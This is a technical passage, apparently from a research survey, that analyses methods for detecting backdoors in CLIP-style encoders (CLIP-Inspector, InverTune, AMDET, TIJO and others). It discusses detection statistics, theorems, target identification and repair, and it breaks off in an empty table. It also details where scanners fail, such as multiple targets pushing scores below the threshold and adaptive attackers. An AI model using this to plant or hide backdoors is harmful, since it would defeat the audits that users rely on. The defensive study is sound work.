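CLIP-Inspector flagged 38 of the 40 poisoned models, a detection rate of 95%, and one of the ten clean ones. All three errors were on datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart. The paper's conclusion gives the detection rate as 94%, but that is the accuracy over all 50 models. Overall accuracy is less informative than the separate results, because a scanner that always answered "poisoned" would have been right 80% of the time.

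If we treat the models as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 83% to 99% for the detection rate and less than 1% to about 45% for the false alarm rate. An auditor who scans mostly honest providers' models would care more about the false alarm rate, and ten clean models are too few to estimate it precisely.

CLIP-Inspector flagged 38 poisoned models but found the target class in only 37 of them. It flagged the other model because of a class that wasn't the target. Counting that as a success is reasonable if the only question is whether to reject the model, but an auditor who went on to examine the named class would be examining the wrong one.

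A more serious limitation is that, for datasets with more than 50 classes, Jindal and colleagues sampled 50 candidates and made sure the true target was among them. An auditor who doesn't know the target can't do that, and 50 classes drawn at random from ImageNet's 1,000 would include it only 5% of the time.

An auditor could scan all 1,000 classes in 20 groups of 50, which would take a manageable 20 hours at most. But at least 19 of the groups would lack the target and so would resemble clean models. If each had a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm, the auditor would expect about two false alarms per classifier, even with an honest provider. Putting all the classes into one candidate set avoids this problem, but it requires 20 times as many searches as a single group, and each step needs 20 times as many text embeddings. If computing those embeddings takes most of the time, the scan would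 take up to 400 hours. No published test covers either option. For a client with 30 classes, the candidate set can be the whole list, and the published results apply more directly.

### Why a threshold of 2?

CLIP-Inspector takes the highest of up to 50 z-scores. If a clean model's scores were independent and normally distributed, only about 2% of them would exceed 2, but the highest of 50 would average about 2.25 and exceed 2 roughly two times in three. A threshold of 2 would then flag most clean models with 50 candidates.

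CLIP-Inspector flagged only one in ten, which shows that the scores behave differently. According to the supplement, the highest score averaged 0.74 for clean models and between 5.27 and 6.05 for the four attacks. The clean average is strangely low. On the clean Caltech101 model, the noise for one class reached an ASR of 33.9%. If the average over all classes was near 5%, as Jindal and colleagues measured for non-target classes on poisoned models, that class should have scored well above 0.74.

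The supplement offers a possible explanation. In a test against an attacker who knows the method, Jindal and colleagues treat a score as invalid because the recovered trigger has an ASR below 50%. The published algorithm contains no such rule, and even in that test they don't seem to apply it to every model. If they applied it to the clean models and counted invalid scores as zero, the low average would make sense. The 50% rule, rather than the threshold of 2, would then be clearing most clean models, and anyone who implements the algorithm as published might see many more false alarms.

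The threshold also means different things for different numbers of classes. Suppose K scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that their squares add up to K. If one score is z, the other K − 1 add up to −z, and their squares add up to at least z²/(K − 1). Therefore

$$z^2+\frac{z^2}{K-1}\le K\quad\Longrightarrow\quad z\le\sqrt{K-1}$$

No score can exceed 7 with 50 candidates or 3 with ten, however strong the backdoor. If a second class rises as high as the target, perhaps because the two look alike, the limit for K candidates drops to √((K − 2)/2), which is 4.9 for 50 candidates but exactly 2 for ten. With ten, any variation among the remaining classes then pushes the score below the threshold. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, is the only dataset in the evaluation with ten classes, and it has the lowest F1, at 0.57. The limit may be only part of the reason, because EuroSAT's classes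 are also hard for the classifier to separate.

Some of the published scores are on another scale. The supplement lists scores of up to 13.32 for the informed attacker, which is higher than any of 50 standardised values can be. These scores are probably the sums S(c) before the second standardisation, since those sums can reach 14. A threshold of 2 is much easier to exceed on that scale, so an auditor has to check which version an implementation uses.

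Jindal and colleagues describe the threshold of 2 as a default fixed in advance, but a figure in the supplement labels it optimal. They also promise an analysis of how sensitive the results are to the threshold, but the supplement doesn't contain one. AUROC can't show this sensitivity, because it depends only on how the models are ranked, not on the threshold.

They advise setting the threshold, where possible, on a small collection of models known to be clean or poisoned. The auditor would choose the value that maximises Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, and use it only for scans with the same number of candidate classes and images. This is practical for prompt-tuned classifiers because tuning one takes only 16 images per class and trains a very small network. An auditor could tune dozens of clean classifiers on a client's class list and measure the false alarm rate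 directly.

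## How is the target found among many captions, and told apart from similar classes?

A class-by-class scan needs a list of classes, which a general-purpose CLIP model doesn't come with. The defender therefore has to narrow down the possible target captions before inverting any triggers, then choose among the remaining candidates, some of which may mean almost the same thing.

### Why nobody can try every caption

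CLIP's text encoder reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of about 49,000. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^k texts of length k, so there are more than 100 trillion possible three-token texts, and most captions are longer. Nearly all of these texts are nonsense, but there is no complete list of the sensible ones. InverTune takes an hour for each inversion, so even inverting just the 1,000 ImageNet class names would take about six weeks on one graphics card.

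A defender can avoid lists by treating the target as another unknown in the optimisation. In *SEER* (2024), Zhu, Ning and colleagues search for the image trigger and the target text together, in the embedding space that images and texts share. They report a detection rate of over 92% without training data or knowledge of how the model will be used. However, a point in the embedding space may not correspond to an actual sentence, so a defender who wants to name the target may still have to find words that fit it.

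### InverTune's shortcut

Sun and colleagues let the model reveal the target. Earlier work had found that attacks which merely try to make a poisoned model err, in any direction, tend to end up at the backdoor's target. InverTune therefore starts with a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), a single small pattern that makes a model misclassify most images. If r is the pattern, ε the limit on its size, y the true class of image x, and t_k the text of class k, the search solves

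$$\max_{\lVert r\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\max_{k\ne y}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+r),g(t_k)\big)-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+r),g(t_y)\big)\Big]$$

where D is the set of images. CLIP-Inspector's margin loss rewards a lead for one class that the auditor chose in advance. Here any wrong class will do, and it may differ from image to image.

The defender then classifies the images with and without the pattern and picks the class whose share of the predictions has risen most:

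$$y_{\text{target}}=\arg\max_{y\in Y}\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

P_adv(y) is the share of images that the model assigns to class y when they carry the UAP, and P_clean(y) is the share without it. Subtracting P_clean(y) keeps a class from ranking first just because the model often predicts it without the UAP. The candidate set Y contains the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Generating the UAP takes about 20 minutes and the identification step about 30, so the defender can identify a suspected target class in less time than one inversion takes.

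Sun and colleagues state that the UAP doesn't depend on the model's classes, but the loss they give does, since it compares each image with the text of its own class and the texts of other classes. The candidate set therefore affects both the direction of the search and the names it can return.

### What the theorem takes for granted

In the 2025 preprint, Sun and colleagues justified the rule by observation alone. The published version adds a theorem, which rests on a single assumption. The trigger P moves the embedding of every image by about the same vector v:

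$$f(x+P)\approx f(x)+v$$

The vector v points largely towards the target's text, and the encoder is highly sensitive to any change that pushes an embedding along v. According to the theorem, the best universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) therefore sends arbitrary images to the target, as the trigger does.

The first step of the proof is an argument that the strongest wrong class is the target for almost every image, because the model is so sensitive in this direction. The second step replaces the inner maximum in the loss with the similarity to the target's text and drops the term for the true class. The problem is then to find one pattern that moves all images towards the target's text, which is what the trigger does.

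The theorem's result follows almost directly from the assumption that the target is the easiest wrong class to reach, since the search is for the easiest wrong class. The theorem doesn't establish whether real backdoors make the target that easy to reach, and that question remains open.

Part of the assumption would also hold for a clean model, because moving an embedding towards a text always raises their similarity efficiently, whether the text is "mushroom" or "bee". A backdoor changes how far a small alteration of the pixels can move the embedding. The search also excludes any trigger that alters the image more than ε allows, and there may be no UAP within that limit that has the same effect.

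Omitting the term for the true class is a smaller weakness. Sun and colleagues argue that raising the target's similarity suppresses the true class even without that term, but both similarities rise when the target and true-class texts are close in meaning.

Sun and colleagues' own experiments contradict the theorem's strong conclusion. When they repaired poisoned models with the UAP instead of the recovered trigger, the attacker's triggers kept an average ASR of 53.21%, compared with less than 1% after repair with the recovered trigger. If the two patterns had the same effect on the model, they should have been about equally useful for repair. Sun and colleagues conclude from this that triggers and adversarial patterns are different.

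They also report that the model's output probabilities for UAP images and for triggered images are nearly identical. The KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is below 0.0004 in every case. But the predictions still differ. The model poisoned with BadNet classifies 88% of triggered images as "mushroom" and only 40% of UAP images. One would expect KL values this small from a softmax over raw cosine similarities (τ = 1), which gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.1% whatever the image shows.

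### Six attacks with one target

The rule worked better than the theory behind it. Sun and colleagues applied the rule to six poisoned models, all with "mushroom" as the target. The changes they report correspond to 50,000 ImageNet images.

| Attack | Images classified as "mushroom", without → with UAP | Rise in points | Runner-up | Its rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 6 → 48,623 | 97.23 | agaric | 2.13 |
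| Blended | 18 → 30,547 | 61.06 | doormat | 4.76 |
| BadNet | 18 → 19,981 | 39.93 | echidna | 23.28 |
| SIG | 76 → 18,775 | 37.40 | agaric | 17.59 |
| WaNet | 18 → 13,206 | 26.38 | agaric | 25.99 |
| BadEncoder | 422 → 2,522 | 4.20 | pillow | 0.58 |

"Mushroom" comes first in all six. On the model poisoned with BadCLIP (Liang), the attack that DECREE misses, the UAP works almost as well as the trigger. Sun and colleagues published similarities for ten classes. With the UAP added, images from the nine non-target classes had a similarity of 0.207 to 0.223 with the target's text and at most 0.11 with any other text.

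For WaNet, the warping attack, "mushroom" leads "agaric", another ImageNet mushroom class, by 192 images out of 50,000. A different random sample of 50,000 images would typically have shifted that margin by about 160, and a different UAP might have shifted it further. The correct answer for WaNet was therefore partly luck, though the rule also identified WaNet's target in a second test, on models that Sun and colleagues had first fine-tuned to more than 70% clean accuracy.

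A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) can be much less effective than the trigger. With BadEncoder, the trigger works on 80% of images, but the UAP sends only 5% to the target, "mushroom". The target still stands out because the runner-up gains almost nothing.

The BadNet result is harder to explain because "echidna", a spiny mammal unrelated to mushrooms, gained 23 points. The unrelated runners-up (echidna, doormat and pillow) all have a conspicuous surface, so the UAP may look like spines or coarse fabric to CLIP. If so, their gains came from image models' general weakness to adversarial patterns, not from the backdoor. On a model with a slightly weaker backdoor, an unrelated class as strong as "echidna" could easily outrank the true target.

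Without a UAP, the model poisoned with BadEncoder labels 422 of the 50,000 ImageNet images "mushroom", while the other five models label between 6 and 76 that way. ImageNet is balanced, so about 50 images should show that class. A defender might take 422 as a warning sign before computing any UAP, but would first need the count for a clean CLIP, which Sun and colleagues don't give.

### Why neighbouring classes rise too

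CLIP places texts with similar meanings close together, so a pattern that moves images towards one of them also moves them towards the others. A short calculation shows how much. Let u be an image's embedding and g_j the embedding of the text for class j, all of length 1, and let c_j be the cosine similarity between g_j and the target's text. If a pattern pushes u by an amount a straight towards the target's text, the similarities change as follows:

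$$s_{\text{target}}\to s_{\text{target}}+a,\qquad s_j\to s_j+a\,c_j$$

Rescaling the result to length 1 divides all similarities by the same number, so it doesn't affect which class wins. Class j therefore still beats the target if

$$s_j-s_{\text{target}}>a\,(1-c_j)$$

where the left side is its lead before the push. Take an invented example in which the neighbour's text has a similarity of 0.9 with the target's text and an unrelated class has 0.6. After a push of 0.05, the unrelated class wins only if it started more than 0.02 ahead of the target, but the neighbour needs a lead of just 0.005. After a push of 0.2, the required leads are 0.08 and 0.02. A weak push can thus clear away most unrelated classes and still leave many images with the neighbour, while a strong push settles both.

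This fits the three models in which "agaric" came second. Under WaNet, the UAP converted only about half the images to either class, and "mushroom" and "agaric" nearly tied. Under BadCLIP (Liang), the UAP converted almost all of them, and "agaric" got 2%. This doesn't explain why "agaric" isn't the runner-up in the other three models. The two words mean the same in every model, so the UAPs in those three must have moved images in a direction that wasn't simply that of the target's text.

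Poisoning may also move the embeddings of inputs related to the target. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) compared clean and poisoned encoders on inputs without any trigger. In text encoders for an image generator, a backdoor whose target was the style "black and white" moved the embeddings of related prompts 9.43 times as far on average as those of unrelated prompts. The ratio was 3.17 for a blurry style and 1.50 for the object "dog". The pattern was similar in an image encoder trained without text, where the target was a lorikeet, a kind of parrot. Embeddings of other birds moved slightly more than those of lorikeets, and more than those of unrelated classes.

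Chen and Zhu attribute this to the attacker's training, which must draw triggered inputs to the target while leaving clean embeddings where they were. The target stays roughly in place, and the region around it deforms. Chen and Zhu didn't test CLIP's image encoder, and the effect was weakest for objects such as "dog". A mushroom is also an object, so the closeness of the texts is probably the main reason "agaric" rises.

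In a sense, "agaric" isn't wrong, because most of these attacks tied the trigger to the general idea of a mushroom, and two class names can describe that idea. The most informative summary of the WaNet result may be that the two mushroom classes together gained 52 points.

### What a wrong guess costs

Sun and colleagues deliberately aimed their defence at the wrong class on the model poisoned with BadCLIP (Liang). The classes they tried included two that ranked below "agaric". The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of the attacker's own trigger.

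| Class aimed at | Rank in the identification step | Rise in points | ASR after repair | Clean accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mushroom | 1 | 97.23 | 0.49% | 55.25% |
| agaric | 2 | 2.13 | 0.97% | 55.70% |
| maillot (a swimsuit) | 3 | 0.00 | 49.38% | 55.99% |
| cardigan | 5 | 0.00 | 57.56% | 56.19% |
| bee | chosen at random | – | 78.88% | 56.48% |

Using "agaric" as the target works almost as well as using the true target, but using "bee" is little better than fine-tuning on clean data without any trigger, which left an ASR of 86.03%. A defender who chose "bee" couldn't detect the mistake from clean accuracy, which is slightly higher after the failed repairs, so the model would seem fine but still have its backdoor.

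The table's first two rows support the importance of meaning, but the rest can't establish a trend. Sun and colleagues see a gradual decline across the table, in which even lower-ranked labels help somewhat, but help less as their meaning moves away from the target. However, "maillot", a swimsuit, ranked third with a rise that rounds to zero, which is at most two images out of 50,000. Its rank is therefore not evidence of how close it is to the target, and a swimsuit is no more like a mushroom than a cardigan is. The 49%, 58% and 79% figures each come from a single repair, so the differences between them may reflect chance or how much each recovered pattern happened to disturb the backdoor.

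CLIP-Inspector's repair experiments support the same conclusion. Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned classifiers on correctly labelled images with a recovered trigger added. When they used the trigger for the class that CLIP-Inspector flagged, the average ASR fell from 84.4% to 6.1%. When they used a trigger recovered for a non-target class, it fell only to 47.0%, not much better than the 52.7% with random noise.

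Part of the apparent benefit of a wrong-class trigger comes from SIBA, the sparse attack. SIBA's attack success rate (ASR) dropped to 5.4% with a wrong-class trigger, but fine-tuning on clean images without any trigger also lowered it to 8.3%. For WaNet, the ASR was 70.0% with the wrong-class trigger and 5.3% with the right one.

Finding a class similar to the target is thus good enough for repair, but some other uses require the exact class. Someone looking for the poisoned pairs in a training set might search the captions for the target's name, and a search for "agaric" would miss captions that only mention mushrooms. An operator who wants to know which decisions an attacker can steer also needs the right class, particularly if two similar classes have very different consequences, such as an edible and a poisonous fungus.

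### Aircraft, textures and satellite images

When every class on the list resembles several others, it is harder to detect a backdoor as well as to name its target. The three models that CLIP-Inspector misjudged are examples. It flagged a clean classifier for aircraft types (FGVC), and it missed a WaNet backdoor in a classifier for textures (DTD) and a BadCLIP (Bai) backdoor in one for satellite images (EuroSAT).

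The tables in Jindal and colleagues' paper imply that CLIP-Inspector flagged the EuroSAT model poisoned with WaNet for the wrong class. By dataset, CLIP-Inspector missed one target on DTD and two on EuroSAT. By attack, it missed one for BadCLIP (Bai) and two for WaNet. The paper names two models that CLIP-Inspector missed, DTD with WaNet and EuroSAT with BadCLIP (Bai), so the third missed target must belong to EuroSAT with WaNet. The paper doesn't list that model among its failures, so CLIP-Inspector must have flagged it because of some other class.

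CLIP-Inspector wrongly flagged two classes on FGVC and one on EuroSAT, which agrees with the counts by attack. One of the three was in a Blended model and one in a WaNet model, which leaves one for the clean FGVC model. The WaNet model is the EuroSAT one, so the Blended model must be an aircraft classifier for which CLIP-Inspector flagged the true target and one extra class.

CLIP-Inspector made all of its errors on the aircraft, texture and satellite image datasets, where it found 9 of 12 targets and flagged three wrong classes. On the other seven datasets, it found all 28 targets and flagged no other class.

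Jindal and colleagues attribute the errors to classes that are hard to separate. When tested on classes left out of the tuning, their clean models were least accurate on these datasets, at 32% to 50%. They add that a classifier this weak wouldn't be worth backdooring. But the clean model for the EuroSAT satellite images was right 91% of the time on the classes used for tuning, which a client might well find good enough.

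On EuroSAT, the search found the backdoor, but the comparison between classes failed to single out the target. For BadCLIP (Bai), the trigger recovered for the true target had an ASR of 99.6%, one of the highest in the whole evaluation. EuroSAT has separate classes for annual crops, permanent crops and pasture. If a pattern aimed at one kind of farmland can succeed almost as easily as a pattern aimed at another, the true target no longer stands out, and with only ten candidates, a second high value is enough to lower the score to the threshold.

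### More than one target

Two classes can also both rank high because the attacker planted two backdoors. In the BadCLIP (Liang) model with separate triggers for "mushroom" and "lemon", the rule of Sun and colleagues ranked these two classes first and second. A single round of repair aimed at one target lowered the attack success rates from about 98% to 0.62% for "mushroom" and 2.20% for "lemon", probably because the two backdoors rely on many of the same parts of the model.

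With four targets, one round wasn't enough:

| | mushroom | lemon | ski | swing | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 99.54% | 99.76% | 99.41% | 99.50% | 58.40% |
| After one round | 23.47% | 20.89% | 0.72% | 22.08% | 56.43% |
| After two rounds | 2.34% | 0.89% | 0.08% | 1.36% | 54.81% |

The drop for "ski" suggests that the first round targeted that class. A UAP can send each image to only one class, so if one backdoor is easier to activate than the others, it may attract nearly all the images and hide the other backdoors. Repeating the identification after every repair uncovers the remaining targets one at a time. Each round lowers clean accuracy, by about 2 points in this test, and the defender has to decide when to stop.

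Several targets also lower the highest score that CLIP-Inspector can give. If m of K candidate classes are equally suspicious and all the others are equally unsuspicious, the standardised score of each suspicious class is

$$z=\sqrt{\frac{K-m}{m}}$$

With 50 candidates, the highest score a target can get falls from 7 when there is one target to 3.4 when there are four, and with ten it reaches the threshold of 2. With ten candidates, three targets lower it to 1.5, so the backdoored model would pass as clean. Neural Cleanse measures distance from the median, which a few extreme classes barely change, and doing the same might make CLIP-Inspector more robust. Jindal and colleagues planted only one backdoor per model, so neither the weakness nor the remedy has been tested.

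### Targets that aren't on the list

InverTune can only name classes in its candidate set. Sun and colleagues consider the 1,000 ImageNet classes sufficient. They argue that these cover most real-world cases and are so closely spaced in meaning that a target missing from the list would have a close relative on it. The defender could find that relative through WordNet, the dictionary of related concepts from which ImageNet takes its classes, and use it in place of the target, as "agaric" stood in for "mushroom".

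ImageNet's coverage is uneven, however, with more than a hundred dog breeds but hardly any kinds of people, and no politicians, brands or abstract ideas. Someone attacking a content filter would more likely choose a phrase such as "safe for children" than an ImageNet class such as a fungus. The proposal to use WordNet is also circular, because the defender must know the target before looking up its relatives.

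No published experiment tests the claim. All the targets that Sun and colleagues planted (mushroom, banana, lemon, ski and swing) are ImageNet classes, so the true target was always among the rule's options. A direct test would be to remove "mushroom" from the list, compute the UAP without it, and check whether "agaric" ranks first. It probably would for WaNet and SIG. For BadNet, "echidna" already gained more than "agaric", though many of the images that went to "mushroom" would presumably move to "agaric" after the removal.

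A longer list of candidates adds little computation at this stage, unlike in trigger inversion. CLIP embeds each caption once, and a graphics card can then compare 50,000 images with 100,000 captions in seconds, using a single matrix multiplication. A defender could use the captions of a public dataset as candidates and keep ImageNet's classes for computing the UAP.

A long list has the drawback of containing many near-duplicate captions. If hundreds of them mention mushrooms, the converted images will be spread among them, and each may gain only a little. The defender would have to group captions with similar embeddings and add up the gains in each group. The groups would need to be broad enough to capture the target's whole gain but narrow enough to identify the target precisely.

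### Separating close candidates

Suppose the UAP has left two or three suspects. The simplest check is the gap between the first and the second class, which the defender can read off the identification step. The six attacks show that no obvious rule for the size of the gap works throughout:

| Attack | Gap between first and second, in points | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 95.10 | 45.6 |
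| Blended | 56.30 | 12.8 |
| SIG | 19.81 | 2.1 |
| BadNet | 16.65 | 1.7 |
| BadEncoder | 3.62 | 7.2 |
| WaNet | 0.39 | 1.0 |

Requiring a gap of 5 points would reject the correct answers for BadEncoder and WaNet. Requiring the top class to rise at least twice as much as the runner-up would accept the answer for BadEncoder but reject those for BadNet and WaNet. The gap may be small because the runner-up is a near-synonym of the target (as with WaNet), a second target, or a class like "echidna" that gains for unrelated reasons. A defender can distinguish near-synonyms from the other cases by quickly computing the similarity between the two texts.

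Repeating the whole procedure from new random starting points, at about 50 minutes per run, separates the backdoor's effect from accidents of a particular UAP. An unrelated class that ranks high only because of one UAP's texture should drop in the next run, whereas the target should rank high again. On a clean CLIP, the top class did change from run to run. For a model like the WaNet one, the top class might alternate between "mushroom" and "agaric", so the defender should check whether the top classes have similar meanings rather than require the same name each time. Sun and colleagues report only one result per attack for their poisoned models, so it isn't known how stable the ranking is.

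The most direct comparison, used by CLIP-Inspector, is to recover one trigger for each suspect class and measure how far that class leads its nearest rival on new images. An unrelated suspect such as "echidna" should fail this test, because the backdoor does not help a search aimed at it. The test is less decisive for near-synonyms. In the calculation above, a push of size a towards the target increases its lead over class j by only a(1 − c_j). If the two texts have a similarity of 0.9, the lead grows by only a tenth of the push, because the rest raises both classes equally. The true target may then have a small lead even though the backdoor is strong, which may be what happened to CLIP-Inspector on the satellite images.

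A defender can avoid this problem by measuring the margin twice. The first measurement leaves out the suspected class's near-synonyms, and a large margin shows that the pattern reaches the right region of the embedding space. The second compares only the near-synonyms with each other to find which name fits best. If neither "mushroom" nor "agaric" fits clearly better, "some kind of mushroom" is a more accurate answer than either class name.

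## What if the trigger is in the text?

All the searches so far look for a pattern in the image, but a backdoor can also respond to a word or phrase. This matters wherever outsiders supply the text. For example, adding an odd string of letters to an image search for cars might bring up aeroplanes. Image generators that use CLIP's text encoder can inherit the same backdoor, because they generate images from its embeddings.

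BadCLIP (Bai) realigns the text embeddings, as Jindal and colleagues note, but its trigger is in the image, so the defender still searches over pixels rather than over words, as a text trigger would require.

### Why words are harder to recover than pixels

Gradient descent needs to change the input in small steps. A defender can do this with an image, for example by making a pixel 1% brighter and seeing whether the loss falls. Text doesn't allow such steps. No word lies 1% of the way from "dog" to "cat", because the text encoder looks up each token in a table that holds one vector per token.

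Trying every possible trigger works only for very short ones, because a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^k triggers of length k. A defender could test each of CLIP's tokens on its own, but there are 2.4 billion possible pairs of tokens, and the defender doesn't know k.

The usual workaround is to search over vectors instead of words. In the simplest version, gradient descent adjusts a token's vector without restricting it to entries in the embedding table. The resulting vector may activate the backdoor without matching any word.

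Another version keeps the table and treats each position in the trigger as a mixture of all the tokens. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, used it on language models such as BERT, which has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. If e(c_j) is the vector of token j, position i of the trigger gets the vector

$$e_i=\sum_{j=1}^{V}\alpha_{ij}\,e(c_j),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(w_{ij}/T)}{\sum_{l=1}^{V}\exp(w_{il}/T)}$$

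The search adjusts the numbers w_ij, and the softmax turns them into shares α_ij that add up to 1. If one share is 1 and the rest are 0, the mixture is a real token.

### A temperature that trades real words against local optima

T is a temperature that determines which mixture of tokens enters the model, so changing it changes the input. CLIP's temperature, τ, divides the similarities at the output, so it never changes which class scores highest.

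Suppose one token has w = 3 and all the others have w = 0. With BERT's vocabulary, that token makes up 0.07% of the mixture at T = 1, 84% at T = 0.25 and more than 99.99% at T = 0.125.

At a high temperature, the loss changes smoothly and the search progresses quickly, but it tends to end at a mixture of tokens that isn't a word. The model wasn't trained on such mixtures, so its behaviour on them is largely arbitrary, and the search can find one that changes the predictions even in a clean model. At a low temperature, the mixtures are close to real tokens, but the loss is so uneven that the search gets stuck on words that don't activate the backdoor.

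Shen and colleagues therefore change T during the search. They check the loss at regular intervals and halve T if the loss is small. Otherwise, they multiply T by five, up to a maximum of 2, and add random noise to the numbers w_ij. They accept a trigger only when every position has settled on a single token and the loss is still small. The method relies on the true trigger having a very small loss at every temperature. A word with a large loss must then be a local optimum, so the search can safely leave it.

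An experiment with 20 poisoned and 20 clean models for each of three language tasks shows what each part contributes. The published precision and recall work out to these counts per task:

| Search | Poisoned models missed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| T never reduced | 1–2 | 13–15 |
| T reduced but never raised again | 4–6 | 0–1 |
| Full method | 1–3 | 0–1 |

The full method was 90.5% to 97.5% accurate on more than 1,500 models from TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection. Attackers who knew the method could reduce its accuracy to 55–65%, but their attack success rate (ASR) then fell to about half.

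Shen and colleagues searched for a trigger for each possible output label in turn. Someone with only CLIP's text encoder has no labels to search through, and the target could be the embedding of any text or image, so they would first need a target before they could run this kind of search.

### AMDET: looking for texts whose tokens become alike

AMDET, the method from *Assimilation Matters* (December 2025), scans a text encoder without prior knowledge of the training data, the trigger or the target. A text encoder outputs a vector for each token as well as one for the whole text. AMDET relies on Wang and colleagues' observation that, in a poisoned encoder, the token vectors differ in ordinary text but become very similar when the text contains the trigger.

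They measured this by averaging the cosine similarity of all pairs of tokens in a text. The average was typically around 0.8 for 375 triggered texts, clearly higher than for 375 ordinary ones. DECREE uses the same average to scan image encoders, but it compares different images, whereas AMDET compares the tokens within one text.

Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity to attention, the weights that set how much information each token takes from the others. Most of the attention normally goes to the marker that opens the text, but in a triggered text it goes to the trigger. All the tokens then take in much the same information, which displaces their own meaning. During the attacker's training, attention shifted and similarity rose at almost the same time.

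Attention also concentrates on one token in ordinary texts, so this concentration can't be the whole explanation. The paper's proof accounts for the difference by assuming that attention is even more concentrated in triggered texts, and that the opening marker contributes little information compared with the words around it. Under these assumptions, words lose their differences only when they are near a trigger. The measurements fit this account, but the proof doesn't show why the attacker's training would produce these conditions.

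To scan an encoder, AMDET inserts one free vector v directly after the opening marker in each of 4,000 ordinary texts. In CLIP, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so a vector in this position can influence the whole text. Let t̂ be the text t with v inserted, g(t) its embedding, and g_i(t) the output for token i. The search minimises

$$L(v)=\sum_t\Big[-\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{sim}\big(g_i(\hat t),g_j(\hat t)\big)+a\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(t),g(\hat t)\big)+b\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(\hat t),g_0(\hat t)\big)\Big]$$

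The first term makes the tokens in a text alike. The second moves the text's embedding away from its position without v. The third favours a v that affects the suspect encoder differently from an anchor g_0, an official or earlier version of the same model that the defender assumes is clean.

The paper gives the weights a and b as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another. If the first term is a plain sum, the other terms would have little effect at either value, since CLIP's 77 token positions give almost 6,000 pairs and each of the other terms is a single cosine. But removing the anchor term reduced the detection rate from 97% to zero, so the code probably averages over the pairs.

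Because v is a vector rather than a word, it only has to reproduce the effect of the whole trigger phrase, so AMDET doesn't need an estimate of the trigger's length. On CLIP, the detection rate stayed above 90% for every trigger length from 1 to 15 tokens.

### AMDET's verdict and its results

AMDET flags the encoder if v passes three tests on new texts:

- In at least 99% of the texts, the average similarity between tokens is above 0.8.
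- In at least 95%, the embedding with v has a negative cosine similarity with the embedding without it.
- At least 80% of the curvature values of the loss around v are positive.

Wang and colleagues included the third test because they also found vectors with backdoor-like effects in OpenAI's original CLIP. They shift v along two perpendicular directions, calculate the loss on a grid, and measure whether the loss surface curves upwards or downwards at each point. The surface was a smooth bowl around the vectors from poisoned encoders and irregular around those from clean encoders.

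Their explanation, that the attacker's training made v a minimum of the loss and clean training did not, isn't convincing. The attacker trains the encoder's weights, while the defender's search minimises the loss over v in both clean and poisoned encoders, so both searches should end near a minimum if they run long enough. Support for the curvature test therefore comes more from the experiments than from the theory.

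Those experiments covered 1,800 poisoned and 1,800 clean models. Wang and colleagues used CLIP, LongCLIP (a version for longer texts) and SigLIP (a similar model with a different training loss). Half of the attacks tied the trigger to a target text and half to a target image. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision, assuming each row had 300 clean models. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the embeddings that v and the real trigger produce.

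| Model | Target | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Similarity to the real trigger's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Text | 91.67% | 13% | 0.86 |
| CLIP | Image | 90.67% | 13% | 0.88 |
| LongCLIP | Text | 98.00% | 13% | 0.83 |
| LongCLIP | Image | 94.65% | 13% | 0.83 |
| SigLIP | Text | 79.67% | 0% | 0.51 |
| SigLIP | Image | 78.66% | 0% | 0.49 |

The average F1 score was 89.90%, and a scan took five to six minutes on an RTX 4090. On SigLIP, AMDET missed a fifth of the poisoned models but raised no false alarms, so the same thresholds seem stricter there. Wang and colleagues suspect that SigLIP's training loss spreads the embeddings out more, which would make a target harder to recover.

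False alarms on CLIP may be more common than the table suggests. In separate tests with the default thresholds, precision was only 75.65%. If those tests also used equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, AMDET flagged 31% of the clean ones. All the clean models were fine-tuned copies of the three base models, so the results show little about how AMDET would perform on a CLIP that another developer trained from scratch. Such a model might have no earlier version to use as the anchor.

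On CLIP and LongCLIP, the recovered vector reveals a lot about the target. A defender could compare the resulting embedding with a long list of captions or, as Wang and colleagues did, pass it to an image generator to get a picture of the target. But AMDET doesn't recover the trigger word, so an operator couldn't use the result to filter search queries.

Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the similarity between tokens and tried to suppress it. AMDET still detected 96% to 97% of these attackers' models. The results don't show whether the similarity fell, so a more effective attempt to suppress it might evade detection more often.

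### Recovering an image patch and a word together

A backdoor can also require a trigger in both the image and the text. Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) developed *TIJO*, which appears to be the first method for recovering an image trigger and a trigger word jointly. They worked with models that answer questions about images. Some of these models had a backdoor that produced the attacker's answer only if the image contained a certain patch and the question contained a certain word.

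In these models, which aren't contrastive, an object detector picks out 36 regions of the image and computes a list of features for each. A second network then combines the features with the question and chooses from a fixed list of answers, so TIJO can search for a trigger for every answer, as Neural Cleanse does for every label.

Sur and colleagues could not find the patch by searching over pixels. The detector may not select the region that contains the patch, and then changing the patch has no effect on the answer. Even when they forced the detector to select that region, a random starting patch barely changed the features, and the gradient vanished. They therefore searched for a vector to add to the features of all 36 regions. They could do this because they assumed that the detector was clean and the backdoor was in the second network.

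To find the trigger word, TIJO uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if another token replaced the current one. Each estimate takes one dot product, so the method can compare the whole vocabulary at every step. It switches to the token with the lowest estimated loss and repeats, usually converging within 10 to 15 steps.

A simple classifier, trained on models known to be clean or poisoned, then turns the lowest loss over all answers into a verdict. The table gives its AUROC, for which guessing would score 0.5:

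| Trigger | Search for a word only | Search for image features only | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
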